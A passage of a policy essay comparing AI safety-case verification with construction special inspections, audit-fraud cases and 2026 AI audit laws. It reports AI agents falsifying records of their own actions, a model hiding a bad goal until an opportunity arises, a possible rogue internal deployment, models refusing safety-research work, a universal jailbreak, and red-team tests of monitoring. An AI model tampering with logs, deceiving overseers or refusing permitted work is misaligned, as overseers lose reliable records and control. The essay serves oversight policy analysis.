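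The visit was originally going to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they questioned in their first report how the company had selected the data, and again after they noted in their second that the data was incomplete, and they saw more each time. The criticism therefore improved the investigation, but any effect on OpenAI's safety is harder to show.

The reviewers found that the agents had researched ways to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained passages that an agent had successfully falsified, all on a small scale. This matters for verifying a safety case from logs. A verifier who counts the attempts in a log to confirm that a developer ran as many tests as it reported is assuming that the log is genuine. Special inspectors also have to consider whether a contractor is hiding something, but the material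 they test cannot alter the results.

The investigation had several limits, which its authors describe:

- OpenAI set the period they could examine. Earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat were all out of scope.
- There was far too much material for three people to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it and describe those agents as often unreliable.
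- OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty.
- They didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, and didn't check its claims.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions.

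METR estimates that a full investigation would take weeks or months. This one was short by that standard, and its title calls it brief. It described in detail what the agents did and why, but its scope kept it from establishing whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. After the Hyatt collapse, the mayor of Kansas City asked the National Bureau of Standards to find the cause. The Bureau reported that even the original design fell short of the code, which an investigation limited to the evening of the collapse might have missed.

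### An estimate just below the limit

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a light one based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

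The second review came out of a much larger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and staff who could explain both. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's.

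In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the internal version gave a central estimate slightly below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the internal version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

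The difference matters because Anthropic's framework has a threshold at that point. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, a model's developer crosses it when two conditions hold:

1. Overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

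In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the project and was giving her own opinion, concluded from METR's larger study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in a financial filing that it might cross it "imminently."

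Concrete that averages 3,950 psi can fail a 4,000 psi requirement because the crushing test is fairly precise. Nobody can measure the speed of AI research nearly as precisely. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Given this uncertainty, 1.97 is little evidence that Anthropic was below the threshold.

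Outsiders can do little to check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

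This is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, and arguably from the public, since publishing a method for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. It is a weaker reason to keep them from a public authority. A special inspector's reports go to a building official and don't have to be published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report, which would let at least one body outside the company see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

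### Tests before release

Some outside checks happen before a model's release, but most test the model or its safeguards rather than assess the developer's argument that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do such testing. METR does too, and published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

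A government institute's test can provide evidence for a safety case without settling what the evidence means. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards, which showed that one kind of attack worked. Someone still had to decide how this affected the claim that the whole system was safe enough to release.

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 contains a smaller example. Earlier Claude models had sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, especially when the UK institute tested them, and Anthropic reported a large improvement. METR objected that the improvement was not much evidence of anything until someone analyzed its cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection. The institute had observed the refusals in testing, but the question of what the improvement showed came up only when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument.

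Outsiders have also tested the monitoring that several safety cases rely on. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Such tests are closer to a special inspector's examination of a weld than reading a report is. Imitating a misbehaving model is a good way to check a developer's claim that its monitors would catch one.

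### Evidence from use

In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic partly because people had already been using the model without disaster. A verifier deciding whether to approve a release would not have that evidence, and neither does a special inspector, who has to finish before anyone moves in. Safe use is also limited evidence, since the Hyatt walkways had been open for about a year when they fell.

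Opus 4.6 was on public sale, so if it could replace researchers, some of its many users would probably have noticed within a few months and said so. The lack of any credible report was therefore reasonably good evidence that it couldn't automate research. It was weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model hiding a bad goal might behave well for weeks until it had a good opportunity to act, and until then its record would look the same as a safe model's.

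Some outside evidence would still be available before a release, because METR could run its own tests of a model's abilities if the developer gave it access in time. But the reviewers turned to evidence from use partly because the developers' own claims gave them little firm evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standard claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

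A developer's staff could supply some of the missing record by using a model for several weeks before its release. OpenAI's three stages already include a period like this. But internal use also carries risk. METR thought a small rogue deployment could plausibly start there.

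## Who chooses and pays the inspector

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it still depends on them for access, and Anthropic could have vetoed some of METR's reviews.

Premise 3 says that the inspector is independent of the builder, but four kinds of independence matter:

- From the builder. The inspector does none of the work and doesn't answer to the company that does it.
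- From the client. Whoever orders the inspection can't pick an inspector for being lenient or drop one for being strict.
- In money. The inspector earns the same whatever the findings are, and the fee covers the cost of doing the job properly.
- In reporting. The client can't keep the findings from the people who need them.

### What the building code requires

The IBC focuses on keeping the inspector independent of the builder. The owner may hire the inspection agency through an agent such as the design professional, but not through a contractor working on the project, which the International Code Council says would create a conflict of interest. The 2015 wording, reproduced in the Structural Building Components Association's *Section 1703 Approvals*, requires an agency to be "objective, competent and independent from the contractor" whose work it inspects. The agency must also disclose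 possible conflicts of interest to the building official and the design professional.

The code doesn't make the agency independent of the owner, who chooses it, pays it and can replace it. The code seems to rely on the owner wanting a sound building, and on the building official, who approves the agency and may visit the site to check that its inspectors are doing their job. The agency is more independent in its reporting. It sends its reports to the official as well as to the design professional, so an owner who would rather ignore a defect can't stop the official from hearing about it.

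New York City applies the hiring rule strictly. Its Department of Buildings warned in *Buildings Bulletin 2011-024* (2011) that if a contractor who isn't also an owner hires the inspection agency, both the contractor and the agency face enforcement action. Special inspectors in the city can't have a financial or other interest in building, making or maintaining anything they inspect. The city revised its requirements for agencies and inspectors in *Special Inspectors and Special Inspection Agencies* (2023) to match a newer version of its building code.

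Chicago lets the contractor employ the inspection agency but still requires the agency to be independent of that contractor. Under the Chicago Construction Codes' *Special inspections and tests, contractor responsibility and structural observation*, the agency discloses its conflicts of interest to the owner and the design professional and sends them its routine reports. The building official may ask for a final report, but otherwise hears only about defects that the contractor hasn't fixed.

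Cities also differ on whether the design professional may act as the special inspector. New York allows it if the designer has no financial arrangement with the contractor, while *Special Inspections and Tests, Contractor Responsibility and Structural Observation* in the D.C. Municipal Regulations forbids it. The designer knows the drawings better than anyone but has a reason not to report their own mistakes. A consultant who helped write an AI developer's safety case and later reviewed it would have the same conflict of interest.

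### When the contractor is also the owner

The Bellevue City Code and the City of Austin's *Special Inspections Process* (2020) both keep the exception that lets a contractor hire the inspection agency if the contractor also owns the building.

The inspection firm Froehling & Robertson criticizes this exception in *Should the Contractor Employ the Special Inspector?* A contractor who owns the building can fire an inspector for testing too often or reporting too many defects, and may refuse to share the reports with the rest of the project team. Some contractors set up a temporary shell company to act as the owner, then sell the building soon after finishing it, so the long-term owner has no say in the inspections. The building official could reject an inspector who lacks independence, but the firm writes that this rarely happens.

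Froehling & Robertson has a financial interest because it sells inspections, but its complaint is plausible. The code normally relies on the owner to want defects found, but here the owner would have to pay to fix them.

An AI developer is in this position with every model it makes. Unlike a contractor who quickly sells what it builds, the developer keeps its models, so it has some reason to care how they behave later. But if a model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company.

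And unlike an owner-builder's inspector, a verifier working for the developer usually has no public officer to report to.

### A laboratory that made up its results

Testwell Laboratories was one of the largest companies testing construction materials in the New York area. In October 2008, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2008) announced an indictment accusing the company of faking tests and inspections. The case involved 102 projects, including the Freedom Tower, the new Yankee Stadium and the Second Avenue subway. A jury convicted Testwell and two of its executives in February 2010.

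Testwell did no construction. Either a contractor or the owner hired it, according to the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v. Kancharla* (2014). At the Freedom Tower it worked for the site's developer, so it had the independence from the contractor that the IBC requires.

Much of Testwell's fraud consisted of reporting tests it had not done. Before a project begins pouring concrete, a laboratory should make four mixes, crush samples of each over 56 days, and recommend one. Testwell did this properly six to eight times a year and used software to produce another 200 to 300 reports without any tests. The New York Court of Appeals noted that Testwell usually charged about $4,000 for real tests but only $300 or $500 for the fake reports. Clients who knew the usual price had reason to be suspicious.

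Testwell also changed the results of tests it had done. Its software flagged figures that implied the concrete was too weak, and a supervisor then told staff what to enter instead. Investigators found that employees had altered data several thousand times, on more than 100 projects.

Public agencies caught Testwell largely by repeating its tests and reading its paperwork closely. The Freedom Tower's design required concrete of 12,000 psi, and Testwell certified that every test between May and September 2006 had reached it. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey then began its own tests, which averaged about 10,000 psi, and only a third of the pours ever reached 12,000. Cores drilled from the finished concrete tested at 9,000 psi, below the minimum average of 10,200 that the ACI 318 rule for cores would have required.

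In late 2007, a state agency paying for a college expansion noticed that Testwell had reported weld tests on steel that had no welds. The reports listed one piece more than 36 times. When the agency complained, Testwell sent revised reports with even more errors. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office began its investigation in March 2008, about eighteen months after the Port Authority started its own tests.

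Nobody had found structural problems in the affected buildings' concrete by February 2010, according to The Architect's Newspaper's *Concrete Wrongdoing Set in Stone* (2010), although some ramps at Yankee Stadium needed repairs for cosmetic cracks. The engineers' safety margins and the suppliers' decent concrete probably prevented structural problems.

The city responded by checking the laboratories itself. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Increased Oversight of Concrete Testing at Construction Projects in New York City* (2009) announced a public laboratory and a new Concrete Unit of two engineers and two inspectors. The unit would make spot checks at building sites, audit the 35 licensed private laboratories, and compare their results with tests on its own samples. The city also ordered new tests at 82 sites, with at least one test for every 10,000 square feet of floor. Claims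 Journal's *Concrete-Test Company Guilty of Racketeering in New York City* (2010) reported that the spot checks had led to dozens of violation notices by the time of the verdict.

Owners still chose and paid the laboratories, but a laboratory that invented a result now risked having someone else test the same concrete. Two laboratories besides Testwell also faced fraud charges. One pleaded guilty in July 2010, and in *District Attorney Vance Announces Indictment in Enterprise Corruption Construction Fraud Case* (2011), Manhattan prosecutors accused the other of creating nearly 3,000 reports on concrete mixes without any legitimate test results.

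### The Gujarat experiment

Testwell was independent of the builder and still cheated, but one case can't show which arrangement would have prevented it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring many polluting factories to have a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

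Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. So many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements, as Testwell skipped its tests.

The experiment covered 473 factories near the state's two largest cities over two years. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system:

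- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

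The other 240 factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges measured the same pollutant and found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

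Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities such as electricity at about a tenth of the factories.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. Auditors on a fixed fee could still take bribes if nobody repeated their readings, and repeated readings would matter less if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more clients. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

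### What would work for AI

Central funding would be fairly easy to copy for AI verifiers. A fund could cover the cost of a thorough review, and the verifier wouldn't lose income by criticizing the developer. But the fund might depend on four or five companies, and if contributions were voluntary, one of them could threaten to stop contributing after an unfavorable report.

Random assignment would do less for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year. Only a handful of organizations can carry out the deepest checks on frontier models. If there were three, each developer would draw the same one about a third of the time and would soon have worked repeatedly with all of them. Verifiers also have different skills, so one that is good at testing for deception may be a poor choice for judging whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Still,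 someone other than the developer could choose the most suitable verifier, and the developer would at least lose the power to dismiss it.

Repeating a sample of the checks should work well for conformity, because a second verifier can run the same test on an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's pollution may change between visits. But there would be few reviews, so random repeats could easily miss a dishonest verifier. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies fifteen has about a 96 percent chance of facing at least one repeat, while a verifier who falsifies two has only a 36 percent chance. It would make more sense to repeat the most important parts of every review, though a second verifier with deep access would also give thieves a second target.

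Paying for accuracy is much harder to transfer, because it requires a right answer to check against. Two engineers measuring the same smoke should get similar numbers, but two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a survey of 16 employees supports a claim. If reviewers' pay depended on agreeing, they might learn to predict each other's opinions. Such bonuses would be safer if used only for measurements, such as how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks.

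The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them. A truthful report about an AI model would do less good if nobody had the power to act on it.

### How developers choose reviewers now

At present, AI developers usually decide whether to allow an outside review. Under Anthropic's policy, the trust that helps oversee the company can also request an outside review of a risk report, but the policy gives no such right to governments or customers. It requires a review of some reports on models past the threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic makes the initial judgment of whether a model has crossed that threshold. In construction, by contrast, the building code and the approved statement of special inspections determine which work needs an inspector.

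METR's position is unusual. It accepts no fee, but it does accept free use of developers' models. This is a weaker dependence than a fee, since METR can't pay salaries with it, but METR would find its experiments much harder without it. Here is how METR compares with special inspectors:

| Kind of independence | Inspector working for a separate owner | Inspector working for an owner-builder | METR reviewing Opus 4.6 |
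|---|---|---|---|
| From the builder | Yes | No | Partly: METR had no part in making the model, but its maker controlled access |
| From the client | No: the owner chooses | No | No: the developer chooses |
| In money | No: the owner pays | No | Mostly: no fee |
| In reporting | Yes: reports go to the building official | Yes, under the model code | No: Anthropic could veto publication |

METR does better on money than most special inspectors do, and worse on reporting.

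The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, writes in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by the developers themselves or by vendors they select. This overstates the case, because government institutes also test frontier models. Public funding makes these institutes financially independent of developers, but they still need the developers' cooperation unless a law requires access.

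### Licensing, pooled funding and lenient evaluators

In June 2026, Anthropic said in a policy proposal that self-assessment is not enough. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the proposal calls for qualified outside evaluators, with standards, licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposal would instead let each developer hire its own auditor. Fathom considers OpenAI's the weakest of the main proposals in ensuring independence, but Fathom advocates licensed verifiers, so it isn't a neutral judge.

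Licensing would keep out plainly unfit organizations, but it does little to make the licensed ones honest. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, and Testwell had a city license. Taking a license away can also be difficult. When New York refused to renew Testwell's license after the indictment, a state judge overruled the city, which had to appeal. If there were only a few AI verifiers, a government might hesitate to remove one even with good reason, because the others couldn't take over its work.

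Pooled funding would weaken the link between a favorable report and the next contract, but only if developers no longer chose their own evaluators. Competitors who pay into a shared fund may also run into antitrust law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent body manage the fund, as one did for an earlier AI safety research fund. It adds that assessors need professional rules and good governance as well as money.

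With government funding, verifiers would not have to rely on developers' contributions. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favored more federal support for independent auditing, partly because commenters worried that companies could capture the auditors they hire. But a government budget can change from year to year, and verifiers might become reluctant to criticize models that the government uses.

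Shopping for a lenient evaluator can be a problem even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous model. A developer that hires one of them has a 20 percent chance of getting an approval. If it can hire all five in private and publish only the best report, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

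1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent

The real increase would probably be smaller, since evaluators looking at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring developers to register each review before it starts and disclose every result could remove most of this advantage. The rule would need to cover informal consultations too, or a developer could ask several evaluators for their views and register only the one it liked. It would also have to let developers change evaluators for good reasons, such as poor security or a lack of expertise.

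Fathom describes its model as a competitive marketplace of licensed verifiers. Competition could make reviews faster and better, but in Gujarat auditors competed by selling cheap reports that kept factories out of trouble. Fathom concedes a marketplace suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and it thinks checks for catastrophic risks should be mandatory.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

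The Federation of American Scientists proposes something closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The federation compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board oversees the auditors of public companies. The proposal would go further, because public companies still generally hire and pay their own auditors.

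The fees would be opt-in, which is a serious weakness. Developers who expected bad reports could stay out, and those who expected good ones would have the most reason to join. A government could encourage developers to join, for instance by buying only from those that do, or it could require them to.

The clearinghouse would also need to be independent. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same influence. An administration could help a favored developer, or punish another, through its choice of auditor. Publishing the criteria for each assignment, and drawing lots among equally suitable auditors, would make this harder to hide.

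The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, a problem that even a perfectly independent auditor wouldn't have fixed.

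Even under neutral assignment, a developer could cut evidence from an auditor's public report, as Anthropic did from METR's in October. If the clearinghouse received the full report in confidence, the developer could keep its secrets from competitors without hiding them from everyone outside the company. The clearinghouse could also compare reports on different developers, and might notice an auditor whose findings were always just good enough to pass.

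## Who is qualified to inspect, and what the AI audit laws of 2026 require

Gujarat's auditors reported pollution far more accurately once the factories no longer chose and paid them, so they must have already known how to measure it. An AI verifier could be honest and still not know how to do the job. Premise 4 is that the inspector is qualified, so somebody has to decide what an inspector must know and then find out who knows it.

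### How New York qualifies its inspectors

Special inspectors usually qualify for one type of work at a time. The International Code Council gives separate exams for subjects such as concrete, masonry and welding, so someone qualified to inspect a masonry wall may not be qualified to inspect the steel frame beside it. The building official then has to approve the inspector or agency for the particular building.

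New York City has a detailed rule of its own, which the city amended in July 2023. Under the New York City Department of Buildings' *Promulgation Details for 1 RCNY 101-06*, an inspection agency registers separately for each category of inspection, and in one of three classes:

- Class 1 agencies can work on any project.
- Class 2 agencies can work on most projects, but not on new major buildings or on the demolition or large alteration of existing ones.
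- Class 3 agencies can work on houses for up to three families, and on alterations of less than 10,000 square feet.

Some work is too dangerous for a class 3 agency to inspect, even on a small house. One example is underpinning, in which a crew extends a foundation downward while the building stands on it.

A class 1 agency must also be accredited by an outside body, which assesses it against ISO 17020, an international standard for inspection organizations. Unless the accrediting body is a federal agency, it must itself follow an international standard and belong to an association whose members recognize each other's work.

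The agency's full-time director, normally a licensed engineer or architect, is responsible for sending qualified people to each job. Supervisors decide whether each inspector is competent and monitor the work on site. The qualifications an inspector needs depend on the task. For fuel-oil piping, the New York City Department of Buildings' *Special Inspection Qualifications* calls for either a licensed engineer or architect with one year of relevant experience, or a technician with the right ICC certification and five years of relevant experience.

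The agency must also own the equipment each inspection needs and calibrate it periodically, because even a skilled technician will get wrong results from a faulty ultrasound device.

Registration lasts three years, and the department can audit an agency at any time. The New York City Administrative Code also requires a public list of agencies and inspectors the city has disqualified. Testwell was dishonest despite its city license, but a system like this should keep out most people who don't know how to test concrete.

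### What an exam can test

An examiner can give a candidate a welded plate with a known crack and see whether the candidate finds it. Two trained people who measure the slump of the same concrete should get nearly the same number. Exams for inspectors work because engineers have already agreed on the methods and on what counts as a right answer.

New York can add inspection categories when construction changes. Its 2023 amendments added categories for open-web steel joists and for buildings made from thick panels of glued timber, each with its own list of qualifications.

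An exam could also test parts of an AI verifier's job. A candidate could compare the hashes of two models, count the attempts in a log, or search training code for a penalty on the model's written reasoning. An examiner could train a hidden fault into a model and see who finds it, though finding a planted fault may be poor evidence that someone can find a natural one.

The adequacy checks have no answer key. If a candidate decides that 40 simulated break-ins cover the threat from a model, an examiner can only compare that opinion with those of other experts, who may disagree. A field can recognize expertise without a standard method, much as universities do when they appoint historians. But the qualification then depends on the judgment of peers and gives the public less assurance than a pass in a welding exam.

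### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory anyway. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law closely follows the frontier AI laws of California and New York, but neither of those requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

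The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers," defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first meet the thresholds, whichever is later.

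The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a signed report, which covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could do better;
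- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work;
- how the auditor did the audit, who took part, and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit," including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. According to Rewind 93.5's local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications and moved the date from 2027 to 2028, so the requirements above are the clarified version.

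Illinois has no exam, license or register for AI auditors, and no official approves one before the work starts. The developer decides whether its auditor is competent. The state attorney general could presumably argue later that an audit by an unqualified auditor didn't meet the law's requirement, but would have to sue after the report was written. In New York City, a construction inspection agency must register for a category of inspection before doing that kind of inspection.

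Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law lets either office request access to the report, but still with redactions. By contrast, a special inspector's report goes to the building official without the contractor editing it first.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The bad publicity from skipping the audit would probably cost it more than the fine.

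### A yearly check on the company

The Illinois audit is a conformity check, similar to the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the developer's limits are safe. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides the content of each.

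This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises a hundred attempts at each test, making only ninety violates its framework, but it can hardly violate a promise of "appropriate testing." A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The audit could still find important problems, because the section it covers also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor might have caught the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey, for example. That mistake might not have broken the law, though, since the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

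Developers don't need the auditor's approval to release a model. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. It can publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, and nobody has to accept the report first. If Google kept releasing four models every seven weeks, it would release about 30 between one audit and the next.

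The closest counterpart in construction is the periodic audit of a steel fabrication shop, though there the building official has at least approved the shop.

### California registers the auditors

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require audits, although an earlier version of the bill did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether developers kept their promises.

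A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was more favorable. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it. The report defends this approach as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But it says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

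On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on who may verify AI systems (Fox-Sowell 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher status, that of independent verification organization (IVO), the kind of verifier Fathom proposes.

The register must exist by January 1, 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from that date without registering. A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as an audit of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording of both laws, the auditor assesses the company's procedures instead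 of the AI system. An outside group that tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack probably isn't conducting a covered audit, unless the test is part of checking those procedures.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure, including the standards it uses. It doesn't have to take an exam. The people on each audit must together have the necessary skills, but the auditor initially decides whether they do. The state can investigate complaints and remove from the register any auditor that breaks the rules.

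Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available." For frontier AI, this qualification could excuse auditors from much of the requirement. A better provision requires every report to describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access, which would keep readers from mistaking a narrow audit for a complete one. The International Code Council's model agreement has a similar rule for special inspectors.

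Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's rules on reports, independence and competence more easily, by following their own profession's standards. They know a lot about internal controls, so they may do covered audits well, but they are less likely to know whether a model is hiding an ability.

SB 813 comes closer to addressing the adequacy question. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) is an auditor that the state has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria and application requirements, so the first IVOs may not be designated until after that date. The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO, considering cybersecurity lapses among other factors. METR's two incidents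 in 2026 would have been relevant to such a decision.

Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, whereas New York City doesn't let inspection agencies choose how to measure the strength of concrete. Letting applicants choose is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but two IVOs could examine the same model differently and reach different conclusions, both with the state's approval.

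Nobody has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't decide the case. Early drafts offered developers much more legal protection. One would have given a developer with a certified model a defense against liability, and a later one would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Those drafts would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for one that was easy to get.

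The four arrangements compare as follows:

| | New York City inspection agency | Illinois auditor | California registered auditor | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits it | The city | Nobody; the developer chooses | The state registers it | The state designates it |
| What it must show | Qualifications for each type of inspection, and accreditation for class 1 | Competence, including experience of employing frontier safety experts | Its procedures, the standards it uses and any certifications | Expertise in assessing AI risks, under criteria due by 2028 |
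| What methods it uses | Those in the building code and its standards | Accepted auditing standards and best practices | Recognized standards, where suitable ones exist | Those it proposes to the state |
| Whether anyone must hire it | Yes, for the work that the code lists | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only if another law requires an audit | No |

Illinois therefore requires audits but does not license auditors. California will register auditors, though its register does not have to open until a year after the first Illinois audits begin, and frontier developers will not be required to hire an auditor.

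### Other states and the European Union

Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has opted for a study, and Connecticut for a voluntary pilot program under its SB 5 law. Ohio has a bill on IVOs, and a draft federal bill would license them nationally.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for something closer to a test of the model itself. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk they are evaluating, experience in testing models and good security.

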